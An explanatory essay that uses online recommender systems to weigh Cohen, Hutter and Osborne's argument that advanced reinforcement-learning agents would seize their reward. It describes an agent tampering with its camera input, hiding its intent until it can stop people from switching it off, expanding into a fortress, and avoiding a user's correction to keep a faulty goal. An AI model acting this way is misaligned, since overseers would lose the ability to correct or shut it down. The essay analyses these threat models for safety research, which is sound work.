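# What online recommenders show about whether advanced AI agents would seize their reward

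## Bandits, recommenders and the question they raise

A recommender system is software that chooses what each user of a website or app sees: the top story on a news page, the next video, the order of posts in a feed. Many recommenders learn from their users by showing an item, recording what the user does, and then favouring items that drew a response. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that covers this kind of trial and error. The *reward* is the number that scores an action, the *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each situation, and training changes the policy to increase the reward.

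Some AI theorists argue that a sufficiently advanced agent that kept receiving reward would intervene in whatever produces the reward and take resources to protect it. Recommenders have used reward from live users for years. They are much simpler than the agents in that argument, but they exist, so we can ask what their record shows. The answer depends heavily on the details of how recommenders work, which are easiest to see by following a single click.

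### From a click to a changed model

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a Microsoft system called the Decision Service, which by early 2016 was choosing stories for the MSN homepage. One pass through it went roughly like this:

1. A reader opens the page. If she is logged in, the server looks up facts such as her age, her location and the topics she has clicked on before. These facts are her *features*, or the context.
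2. Editors have already selected a few dozen articles. The policy usually gives the top slot to the article with the best predicted click rate for this reader, but 33% of the time it picks at random.
3. The system logs the features, the chosen article and the probability with which it chose that article, all under an event ID.
4. If the reader clicks, her browser sends back a reward with the same ID, and a matching program joins the reward to the logged decision. The program waits ten minutes for every event. If nothing arrives, it fills in a default reward, such as 0.
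5. The learner takes the completed record and adjusts the policy's weights.
6. Every five minutes the web servers receive a new model. The next reader meets a policy that the last readers' clicks have changed.

The uniform wait in step 4 matters because clicks on a lurid headline tend to come fast. A learner that counted each click on arrival would overrate lurid headlines for a while.

The *reward channel* is the whole path from the click to the weight update (browser message, log, matching program, reward formula, learner). At MSN the formula simply counted a click as the reward. Social media platforms combine more signals. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, reconstructs the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018 under the name "meaningful social interactions". For each post, a learned model predicts the probability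 that the user will like it, comment on it, and so on. The formula multiplies each probability by a weight that staff set by hand, adds the results, and adjusts the total for how close the user is to the poster. The model is trained on clicks, and the formula uses its predictions to rank posts, so what the system favours depends largely on the hand-set weights.

### What a bandit computes

The learner at MSN was a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly picks one option, receives a reward for it, and learns nothing about the options it passed over. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to find the good ones by playing them.

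Suppose a site has three stories, about cooking, football and an election, and has shown each to ten readers. Cooking got two clicks, football three and the election one, so the estimated click rates are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. After each new showing the algorithm updates the estimate for the story it showed:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \frac{\text{reward} - \text{old estimate}}{n}$$

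where $n$ is the number of times the story has now appeared. With MSN's 33% rate of random picks, football appears with probability 0.67 + 0.11 = 0.78, and each of the others with probability 0.11. Four more readers might go like this:

| Reader | Story shown | Reason | Click | Cooking | Football | Election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Football | current best | no | 0.200 | 0.273 | 0.100 |
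| 32 | Election | random pick | yes | 0.200 | 0.273 | 0.182 |
| 33 | Football | current best | no | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.182 |
| 34 | Cooking | random pick | yes | 0.273 | 0.250 | 0.182 |

Cooking now leads, so reader 35 will probably see it. If the algorithm had always shown the leader, reader 34 would have seen football again and the estimate for cooking would have stayed at 0.20, however good the story was. Trying options other than the current favourite to learn about them is called *exploration*.

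Random picks also distort the data, since the log holds far more football than cooking. Agarwal and colleagues correct for this by dividing each reward by the probability of the choice that earned it. A click on a story that had a 0.11 chance of appearing counts about nine times; a click on one with a 0.78 chance counts about 1.3 times. To estimate how some other policy $\pi$ would have done on the same $N$ readers, they compute

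$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,\frac{r_t}{p_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the context, $a_t$ the article shown, $r_t$ the reward and $p_t$ the logged probability. The indicator keeps only the cases in which $\pi$ would have made the same choice. So the logged probability belongs to the reward channel too. A false probability in the log would mislead the learner much as a false click would.

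The example above treats all readers alike. A *contextual bandit* uses their features: it receives some facts about the user, picks an option, observes the immediate reward and updates. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, built one for Yahoo's front page. In its simpler version, the algorithm boils each reader down to a vector $x$ of six numbers, keeps a weight vector $\hat\theta_a$ for each article $a$, and shows the article with the highest value of

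$$x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top M_a^{-1}x}$$

The left-hand term is the predicted click rate, and the right-hand term is a bonus for uncertainty. $M_a$ accumulates the features of readers who have already seen the article, so the bonus shrinks as the algorithm gathers data on similar readers. $\alpha$ sets how much the algorithm explores. When Li and colleagues replayed logged Yahoo traffic, their method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the features.

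### How far ahead the learner looks

Each of these updates credits a story only with the click that followed it and takes no account of what the reader does next week. A learner that updates this way is *myopic*.

Reinforcement learning in general allows for actions that alter the next situation as well as the present reward. It then scores an action by a sum of rewards over time,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

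where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Say that one story earns a click now and puts the reader off for her next three visits, while another earns nothing now and a click on each of those visits. With $\gamma = 0$ the scores are 1 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.5$ they are 1 and 0.875, and the quick click still wins. With $\gamma = 0.9$ they are 1 and about 2.44.

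Li and colleagues give their algorithm the goal of maximising total clicks in the long run, but in the standard bandit set-up this goal doesn't require planning ahead. That set-up, as Agarwal and colleagues state it, assumes that contexts and rewards come independently from fixed distributions. Under that assumption, what the system shows today has no effect on who visits tomorrow or what they like, so picking the best story for each reader separately also gives the best total. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that real sites meet the assumption only for stretches at a time, since breaking news, for example, can shift the interests of many of MSN's readers at once. The assumption also excludes the possibility that a recommender changes its users. A deployed bandit may still change them, but its formula has no term for the later benefit. Whether its updates can end up favouring such changes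 anyway is a harder question.

Most deployed systems seem to be at the short-sighted end. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023), a paper from Google Research, describes most recommender research, and most practical recommenders of any importance, as "local, myopic optimization". "Local" here means that a recommendation to one user takes no account of its effect on other users or on the people who make the content. The paper treats this as a defect and argues for optimising over long horizons with methods such as reinforcement learning. A *long-horizon recommender* is trained to increase total future engagement, which makes it more like the agents that worry the theorists.

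### Frozen policies and live ones

A policy can stop learning, whether or not it is myopic. An operator can train it on stored data, fix its weights and deploy it. After that, users' clicks don't change the policy until someone retrains it.

*Online learning* closes that gap by repeatedly updating the system from the feedback that its own deployed behaviour produces. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a large example from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A program joins a queue of users' actions with a queue of features to make training examples, and the model trains on these as they arrive. The system then updates the live servers every few minutes. The full model can run to several terabytes, too much to copy that often, so the system sends mainly the parameters for users and items that appear in the latest data. ByteDance does this because users' interests drift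 quickly and a stale model predicts them badly. Li and colleagues describe a halfway arrangement for Yahoo, in which the system learns from a small share of traffic and shows everyone else whichever article currently looks best.

The arguments about reward seizure concern an agent that will still receive reward. If future reward depends on the state of the channel that delivers it, the agent can gain by controlling that channel. Once a policy is frozen, later reward no longer reaches its weights, so no update can strengthen a habit of interfering with the channel. A frozen policy could still act on a goal it picked up in training, so freezing doesn't prove that it is safe. An online recommender keeps learning from reward while in use, so it has the live channel that the arguments require.

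It mostly lacks the other ingredient, planning. The arguments are about a *planning agent*, which uses a model of the world to predict the consequences of possible actions and chooses by those predictions. The MSN bandit predicted click rates for a few dozen articles, but it never computed what would happen to its reward if somebody edited the log.

### Clickbait, changed users and a changed channel

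People often describe three different failures in the same words, and recommenders are where the confusion does most damage.

When a headline promises more than its article delivers, readers click and soon leave. The log correctly records each click, the formula correctly turns it into a 1, and the policy learns to show more such headlines. This is *gaming a proxy*. The operator uses clicks as a stand-in for something else, such as satisfied readers who come back, and the policy raises clicks without raising the rest. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012. Clickbait thumbnails were soon everywhere, and the company switched to expected watch time, so a video abandoned after one minute earned only one minute of credit. Optimizing for clicks doesn't always do this much harm. Agarwal and colleagues report a gain of more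 than 25% in click-through rate on one segment of the MSN page over two weeks, while sessions per user and session length held steady or improved.

*Changing the user* is different. Suppose a month of angry political stories gives a reader a stronger appetite for them, so she clicks more. Every record is accurate, and she may sincerely want what she now clicks on. The change doesn't have to be bad. A recommender that tries unfamiliar music on a listener may give him a taste for jazz. The Knight essay mentions in passing that exploration shows whether a user likes new kinds of content and may also give the user new interests.

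*Changing the reward channel*, also called *reward tampering*, means altering how the system computes or records reward. On MSN, this would have meant sending a reward message for a click that nobody made, editing stored records, or rewriting the formula so that a missing click counted as 1. In reward seizure, the agent also prevents people from reversing the change. The MSN bandit couldn't do any of this directly, because it could only choose among articles. It could influence the channel only through what readers chose to click.

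The research literature draws these lines differently. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), lists three forms of reward tampering: rewriting the code of the reward function, manipulating its inputs, and "feedback tampering", which means influencing the users who train a learned reward model. By that definition, some changes to users count as tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classes tampering with the reward function's inputs as one kind of gaming, but not the only kind. Both usages make sense in their own settings, but the people who supply a recommender's feedback are also the people it serves, so a broad enough definition would count every successful advertisement as an attack on a reward channel. It is cleaner to put the boundary at the click, and to treat anything that alters the reader before it as a change to the user and anything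 that alters the record after it as a change to the channel.

### Two quick answers

Do online recommenders show that advanced agents would seize their reward? One quick answer is that recommenders already seize theirs. People who say this are usually thinking of social media, and of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that its algorithms learn to make users more predictable. The opposite answer is that recommenders never seize their reward. On this view, they have had live reward for years and still rank posts, so the theorists' prediction has been tested and proved wrong.

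Both answers need more evidence than their supporters usually offer. "They already do it" needs evidence that recommenders change their users, that training favours those changes rather than causing them by accident, and that the changes involve control of a reward channel. Making users want more angry stories is different from editing the log that records the reward. "They never do it" needs evidence that the systems could act on the channel, understood it well enough to find out how, and still left it alone. An algorithm that can only choose among a few dozen headlines provides no such evidence.

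## The argument that an advanced agent will intervene in its reward

The prediction that recommenders seem to test comes from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They analyse an idealised agent that must learn its goal from what it observes, and conclude that such an agent has a reason to take control of its own reward. Unusually, the argument is supposed to hold even if the operators measure exactly the right thing. In a popular article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Michael Cohen went through the argument one assumption at a time in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

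### The box and the camera

Cohen assumes there is a box with a screen that shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1 that is always right. Cohen makes this assumption to set aside the familiar worry that people reward the wrong thing. An operator wants an AI to raise the number.

Why can't she just type "make the world better"? The agent Cohen has in mind is a program that takes in observations and rewards and puts out actions. He told Hear This Idea that he had seen no convincing proposal for where a sentence would go in that program so that the agent did what the sentence meant, though he didn't think it impossible. (Language models do take instructions as text. But developers use rewards to train them to follow instructions well, so a number still has to reach the learner.)

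So the operator points a camera at the box. Software reads the digits in the image and passes them to the agent as its reward, and the agent learns which of its actions tend to raise the number. After a few months, at least two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- **The box hypothesis:** reward equals the number on the box.
- **The camera hypothesis:** reward equals the number that the camera sees.

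Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so both predict every past reward perfectly, and more data of the same kind won't help. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{camera}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{box}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{camera})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{box})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})}=\frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})}$$

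because the two likelihoods are equal. After a million honest rewards the agent is exactly as unsure as when it started.

An experiment would settle it. Say the box reads 0.6, and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the lens. If the box hypothesis is right, the reward stays at 0.6. In fact it jumps to 1, because the learner only ever receives what comes through the camera. The box hypothesis is now dead. No experiment could have come out the other way, since a number that never passed through the camera would never have reached the agent. This is what Cohen and colleagues mean when they write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". (An experiment could still refute the camera hypothesis in favour of something even closer to the agent, such as the voltage on a wire. That doesn't help the operator.)

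### Six assumptions

An agent has to clear several hurdles between entertaining the camera hypothesis and seizing its reward. In Cohen's spoken account there are six numbered assumptions, which run roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands when information is worth paying for.
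3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with the reward at stake.
5. If its range of actions is rich enough, some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward, and it can find one.
6. It can beat a less capable opponent in a game, if winning is possible at all.

Assumptions 1 to 4 support only the conclusion that the agent would experiment with the sheet of paper. The argument needs the last two assumptions to conclude that the agent would be dangerous.

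Cohen supports assumption 1 with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To score well, it has to use the early rounds of each game to guess what earns points, then test those guesses and exploit what it has found. He thinks much economically valuable work is like this. He concedes that a policy could do well on some narrow tasks without such reasoning, an exception that matters for recommenders.

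He treats assumption 2 as likely but not inevitable, because he has designed an agent that violates it. That agent considers many models of the world and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts. Some model will always predict disaster from a radically new plan, so the agent sticks to familiar ones.

Whether Assumption 3 holds depends heavily on the agent's task. A rational chess program would conclude that it gets reward when it wins at chess. It could in principle suppose instead that it is on a planet called Earth, that a computer there is simulating a board, and that its reward arrives when the computer registers a win, but this is so much more complicated that the program would never bother with it. For an agent whose work already requires it to understand computers and cameras, the camera hypothesis adds almost no complexity. The interviewers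 on Hear This Idea suggested training the agent out of that hypothesis by blocking the camera a few times and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent by some physical route, such as a button. The camera hypothesis then fits the data again once the agent adds an exception ("except when someone presses the button"). The exception makes the hypothesis a little more complicated, and Cohen would like someone to find out whether enough exceptions could make it too complicated to take seriously.

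How much assumption 4 depends on the agent's time horizon is easy to see with some invented numbers. Let the box read 0.6, let the agent give the camera hypothesis a probability of 10%, and let the test cost one full unit of reward. If the camera hypothesis turns out to be true, the agent can keep a "1" in front of the lens from then on and gain 0.4 each time. Its expected net gain from testing is

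$$0.1\times(1-0.6)\times H-1$$

where $H$ is the number of future rewards it cares about. With $H=5$ this comes to −0.8, and the agent should leave the camera alone. With $H=10{,}000$ it comes to 399. The break-even point is 25 rewards. If the agent thinks the camera hypothesis has only one chance in a billion, break-even moves to 2.5 billion rewards, which is the chess player's situation.

### From a sheet of paper to a fortress

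If an agent put a sheet of paper in front of its camera, people would find it a nuisance and switch it off, which would also end its reward. So according to Cohen, a far-sighted agent wouldn't do anything noticeably bad until it could stop people from interfering. The argument needs assumptions 5 and 6 for this step.

One of the hosts asked whether the agent would do something easier and edit the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen answered that this would be no easier. He said somebody could still restore the cell the next day or unplug the machine, so the agent would have to protect the cell as it would have had to protect the camera.

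The agent would keep spending resources even after people were out of the way because, as Cohen put it, a comet might come. Suppose the agent sees a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail to receive maximal reward for the next million years. If more energy and more defences would reduce that chance to one in ten million, a pure reward maximiser prefers the plan that includes them. People see using energy as a drawback, but the agent's objective includes no penalty for it. Cohen describes the result as a fortress around the physical process that provides the reward. Humans would want some of the same energy to grow food.

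This part of the argument seems less secure than the part about the camera. Cohen himself says that an agent with already excellent prospects should be wary of doing things nobody has done before, such as taking apart its own computer. The same caution should apply to some of its building projects. The agent should expand only while expanding is less risky than staying put. The argument doesn't establish when it would stop, and it could still expand far beyond what people could live with.

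Using other AIs as guards doesn't reassure Cohen either. If the guards are also reward maximisers, the stronger agent can offer to secure maximal reward for them too, and they have no reason to refuse. When a host pointed out that large groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world, Cohen agreed that doing so is hard.

A host on Hear This Idea asked whether moderately advanced agents might show a milder version of the problem. Cohen doubted it, because an agent that would get caught should behave well. A well-behaved agent might therefore have no interest in its reward channel, not understand it, or understand it very well and judge that it would lose if it intervened. Good behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the theory is harder to test.

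### Three systems against the assumptions

The table applies the assumptions to a click bandit like the one at MSN, a recommender trained for long-run engagement, and a planning agent that can run code, send messages and spend money. The entries are judgements based on how such systems work, not measurements.

| Assumption | Click bandit | Long-horizon recommender | Planning agent with broad actions |
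|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hypotheses about the source of reward | Fails: it estimates click rates and nothing else | Fails in ordinary designs: it predicts engagement, not how the log works | Plausible, since its work requires a detailed model of the world |
| 2. Rational planning, including for information | Only in a thin sense: it explores, but only to learn about articles | Partly: it values later reward, within a fixed menu of items | Likely, unless designers prevent it |
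| 3. No overwhelming bias towards the intended source | Doesn't arise: it represents neither hypothesis | Mostly doesn't arise | Likely if it already models computers and sensors |
| 4. Cheap experiments | Fails: later gains from tampering count for nothing | Long horizon helps, but it has no direct way to run the test | Likely |
| 5. A route to lasting control | Fails: it picks headlines | No direct route; it can act only through users | Depends on its access and on the defences |
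| 6. Beats those who would stop it | Fails | Fails | Depends on how capable it is |

A click bandit therefore fails almost all of the argument's requirements. One of those failures is its myopia, which Cohen and colleagues list among the approaches to avoiding the problem, along with imitation learning and risk aversion, though they discuss their concerns about each. In the interview Cohen said that a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave in the way he fears, and that people already use myopic reinforcement learning. A bandit that credits each article only with the click that follows has $H=1$ in the formula above, so his theory predicts that it would run for years without intervening in its reward, as such bandits have.

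Bandits aren't entirely short-sighted. The uncertainty bonus in Yahoo's algorithm is a limited way of giving up immediate reward for information, but it covers only the click rates of the articles on offer, so exploring among headlines never includes an experiment like holding a sheet of paper in front of the lens.

Myopia also helps only if the agent is truly myopic. Cohen describes an agent that maximises reward until a timer goes off in an hour. If it could break the timer within an hour and a half, it might have a reason to try. The designers therefore need to consider how long breaking the timer would take, which may be much less time than taking over the world would.

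The middle column is the most relevant to recommenders. A long horizon removes one safeguard and leaves the others in place. The system still can't alter the log, but it can influence the people whose behaviour the log records. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) examines this route.

### Drawing the incentives

Cohen's argument depends on what an agent would come to believe. Another line of work leaves beliefs aside and examines whether controlling some part of the world would raise the agent's reward, given what causes what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with *causal influence diagrams*. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for what the agent is optimising, and a circle for anything else. Arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides, and other arrows show what can affect what.

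One of their running examples is a recommender. The system chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinion, and both the posts and the opinion affect her clicks:

$$\text{posts}\rightarrow\text{opinion}\rightarrow\text{clicks},\qquad \text{posts}\rightarrow\text{clicks}$$

The designers want the system to adapt posts to the user's interests (the direct arrow), but not to polarise her so that she clicks more predictably (the path through her opinion).

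An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it could gain by influencing that variable, apart from anything else its decision does. *Causal Machine Learning* explains the name: control of the variable is a means to utility. To make the idea exact, Everitt and colleagues use a nested counterfactual. Write $U$ for the clicks under the best policy and $O_d$ for the opinion the user would have formed if the system had shown her some other posts $d$. There is a control incentive on her opinion if, for some $d$,

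$$\mathbb{E}[U_{O_d}]\neq\mathbb{E}[U]$$

Here $U_{O_d}$ means the clicks that the same posts would get from a user with that other opinion. Suppose the best policy shows a user political posts, her views harden, and she clicks half the time. Suppose also that she would click on the same posts 30% of the time if she had the opinion that a month of gardening posts would have given her. The posts are the same in both cases, so the 20-point difference is due to the system's effect on her opinion.

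The check is much simpler on the diagram. The incentive can exist only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the diamond. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* stresses that an arrow means only that one thing can affect another, so a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never establish one. An agent also has to be capable enough to use the opportunity, although the same paper leaves open whether that takes advanced causal reasoning.

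A recommender's incentive to influence user opinion depends heavily on what its objective (the diamond in the diagram) measures. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) traces this incentive to two links: content changes opinions, and changed opinions affect clicks within the time window that the objective counts. Both links exist when the window is several months long. A bandit that counts only the click on the present article mostly lacks the link from changed opinion to reward, because most of the change comes after the click. Yet Everitt and colleagues note that a single-decision diagram can also represent the choice of a whole policy. If an operator compares policies by a year of clicks, the link returns, even if each policy is short-sighted from one article to the next.

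One possible fix is to deliberately cut the link between changes in the user's opinions and the reward. Designers can reward the system for the clicks that a model predicts from her original opinions, so that changing them no longer increases the reward. The 2020 paper cautions that this protects her only if no other variable acts as a proxy for opinion. A system with no incentive to change her politics may still have an incentive to change her mood, and in practice the second incentive might lead it to choose the same posts.

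### Tampering with the formula and tampering with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats tampering with the reward function (including the feedback that trains it) and tampering with the function's inputs as separate problems. With Cohen's box, putting the sheet of paper in front of the lens is input tampering, and rewriting the digit-reading software to always return 1 is function tampering.

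The paper illustrates function tampering with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

$$R=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in goal})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in goal})$$

The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but the two reward parameters start out wrong, so that rocks earn reward and diamonds don't. The user corrects the parameters if the agent walks past her. The agent can also flip a parameter by stepping on certain tiles. A standard reward maximiser does best by setting both parameters to +1 and collecting all the rocks and diamonds.

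One remedy is to have the agent score its plans by its current reward function, so that a plan gets no credit for editing the function. The agent's behaviour then depends on whether it takes into account that a corrected function would change its later actions. If it does, it will avoid the user, protect the faulty function and go on collecting rocks. If it instead plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

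Neither version helps with false inputs. In the paper's second grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and even an unmodified reward function would score them as real diamonds. The proposed remedy is to compute reward from what the agent believes about the world, since an agent that taped up the pictures knows they are fake. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly.

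In a diagram of the MSN bandit, tampering would require an arrow from the choice of article to the reward formula, or to the *relationship* between clicks and log entries. Barring an unusual software bug, no such arrow existed, so the bandit had no incentive to tamper.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* applies the word "tamper" to recommenders once. It counts social media algorithms as a present-day case of tampering with the reward process if their intended task is to serve useful content and they really influence users' emotions to get more likes. The paper treats the second condition, which Stuart Russell suggested, as a hypothesis.

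### Does the agent want reward at all?

The argument assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputes this in his essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, and a host of Hear This Idea put the objection to Cohen. Turner argues that the training process uses reward to shape the agent, and that the agent need not come to care about it. The host compared training to dog breeding. A breeder picks the puppy in each litter that is best at a trick and breeds from it. After many generations the dogs are superb at the trick, but none of them has learned that they were being scored.

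The simplest policy-gradient method, a standard way to train a neural network by reinforcement learning, shows why this is at least possible. After taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and receiving reward $R$, the training code changes the network's weights by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The reward sets how hard the code pushes the network towards repeating $a$. The network doesn't need to receive $R$ as an input, predict it, or have any concept of it. If good rankings came before the reward, the update strengthens whatever produced good rankings.

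In reply, Cohen suggested dropping the word "reward" and going back to the agent that plays one unfamiliar game after another. That agent has to learn what counts as success in each game from something it observes, such as the score on the screen or, for a chatbot, a user who says "perfect, that's great". This information reaches the agent through some physical process that the agent can interfere with. Cohen also asked whether a system could get far more reward than any human could without trying to, and said it would take tremendous evidence to persuade him that one could.

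A possible counterexample is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, though most people don't organise their lives around that. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and rather stupid, and that people are only fairly good at leaving descendants. Evolution can test a trait only in real people, and sperm banks are too new for it to have adapted anyone to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks and correct the policy in advance. He expects future algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that leave reward uncollected.

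This reply is good for agents that have to work out their goals as they act, but weaker for systems that have one fixed task and never observe their reward. Most recommenders are closer to the second kind.

Cohen also thinks that part of the dispute is verbal. Others say that a chess program just wants to win, while he says that it has an enormous bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, and he regards these as the same claim. But the two descriptions imply different behaviour once the agent runs an experiment. An agent that *believes* reward comes from winning can change its mind when hacking the scoreboard brings more reward, whereas an agent that simply wants to win learns only that the scoreboard can be hacked. Similarly, a student may use her marks to find out what her teacher values without wanting to forge them. So the substantive disagreement is about whether training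 produces an agent that treats its task as a guess about where reward comes from, or one for which the task itself has become the goal. Cohen argues for the guess because getting stuck on one goal hurts performance. If the star in a video game was always on the right during training, an agent that has settled on "go right" will do badly when the star moves, while an agent that still considers "go to the star" possible will recover.

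Even if Turner is right, the reward channel may not be safe. The agent that protected its love of rocks was avoiding a correction that would have changed its later behavior. Any far-sighted agent with a settled goal might interfere with its training for the same reason, whether or not it cares about reward.

The two views make different predictions about a learner that keeps receiving reward while in use. If Turner is right, each update strengthens whatever came before the reward. A system that has never tampered gets no push towards tampering, however many years of reward it receives. If it stumbles into tampering and the recorded reward goes up, the next updates will make it more likely to tamper again. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the system happens to try, and an agent that foresaw the effect on its own goals might avoid trying it. If Cohen is right, continued reward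 and better algorithms favour agents that track where the reward comes from, and such an agent would look for a test that takes little effort, even if it had never tampered by accident.

Under either view, a bandit that picks headlines is unlikely to do anything dramatic. To tell the views apart, researchers would need to test a learner that understands its reward channel, can reach it, and has never received reward for touching it. Turner's view suggests that this learner would usually keep doing its task, while Cohen's suggests that it would eventually try tampering with the channel if it expected to get away with it.

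## How training updates can change users without any plan to

A bandit algorithm that picks headlines can't edit its reward channel, but it determines what its users see, and what they see may change them. If the changed users click more, those clicks go back into training. Whether training then favours the change depends on what an update computes, as a made-up example with two items shows.

A site shows a user either item A or item B at each of 100 steps. She starts out as an ordinary user. Every showing of B has a 0.1 chance of making her *habituated*, which lasts for good and changes her click rates from the next step on:

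| | Click rate on A | Click rate on B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Habituated user | 0.3 | 0.8 |

B could be angry political stories or it could be jazz, and the arithmetic is the same.

At any single step, A is the better choice for an ordinary user. A recommender that always shows her A gets 100 × 0.5 = 50 clicks. One that always shows her B gets slightly fewer clicks for about ten steps, until she habituates, and many more after that, for a total of about 10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.8 = 76.

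### Two terms in one derivative

Write $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ shows item $a$ to a user in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ for the click rate. Let $d_\theta(s)$ be the share of steps that the policy spends with users in state $s$. It has a subscript $\theta$ because the policy affects which users, with which tastes, it meets. The expected reward per step is

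$$J(\theta)=\sum_s d_\theta(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

Since $\theta$ appears in two places, the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\underbrace{\sum_s d_\theta(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)}_{\text{better choices for the present users}}+\underbrace{\sum_s \nabla d_\theta(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)}_{\text{a changed population of users}}$$

The two terms can favour different actions. Suppose a policy shows A to ordinary users and B to habituated ones, and is then changed to show ordinary users B one time in a hundred. Over 100 steps, an ordinary user will see B once on average, which loses 0.1 clicks because ordinary users like B a bit less. But seeing B also has a 0.1 chance of habituating the user, who will then give 0.3 more clicks at every later step, and on average 49.5 steps remain. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.3 × 49.5, or about 1.5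 clicks. The population term therefore favours B about fifteen times as strongly as the choice term favours A.

With the immediate reward as $R$, the policy-gradient update $\eta R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, averaged over the users and items that the policy meets, comes to

$$\eta\sum_s d_\theta(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=\eta\sum_s d_\theta(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

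because $\pi\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$. This is exactly the choice term. Nothing in the training code differentiates $d_\theta$. A bandit that keeps a running average for each item doesn't compute a gradient at all, but it leaves out the same thing, since it compares the items' immediate click rates among whichever users turn up.

A company that trains on live users has published a formula of this kind. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model that suggests edits to programmers as they type and gets its reward from whether they accept. The published gradient is

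$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(s),\,a\sim\pi(a\mid s,\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s,\theta)\,R(s,a)\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the user's code. $P(s)$ contains no $\theta$, so the formula is exact only if the model's suggestions have no influence on the code it meets next. They clearly have some, as an accepted suggestion becomes part of the file. The effect may be harmless, but the update takes no account of it either way.

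Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derive the same split for any model whose deployment changes its data, and note that ordinary gradient descent on fresh data uses only the part that treats the data as fixed. The other part, which accounts for how the model changes the data, is hard to estimate even deliberately. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates it by deploying two extra versions of the model for each parameter, one with the parameter nudged up and one with it nudged down, and comparing the data that come back. For a model with a million parameters, this would mean two million deployments per update. Plain training seems unlikely to compute this part by accident.

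### What a longer horizon adds

Reinforcement learning over long horizons can include the population term with less computation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the *policy gradient theorem* avoids differentiating $d_\theta$ by replacing the immediate reward in the update with the *action-value* $Q(s,a)$, the expected sum of this reward and all later ones. If showing B changes the user, B's action-value already includes the expected effect on later rewards.

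In the example, suppose the policy will go on to show A to ordinary users and B to habituated ones. At the first step,

$$Q(\text{ordinary},A)=0.5+99\times0.5=50$$

$$Q(\text{ordinary},B)=0.4+99\times(0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.5)=52.87$$

The same update, with $Q$ in place of $R$, pushes the policy towards B. In an endless version of the example with discount factor $\gamma$, the push changes direction when $\gamma$ reaches about 0.77. The learner doesn't need a concept of habituation, because it can estimate $Q$ by recording how many clicks tend to follow each choice.

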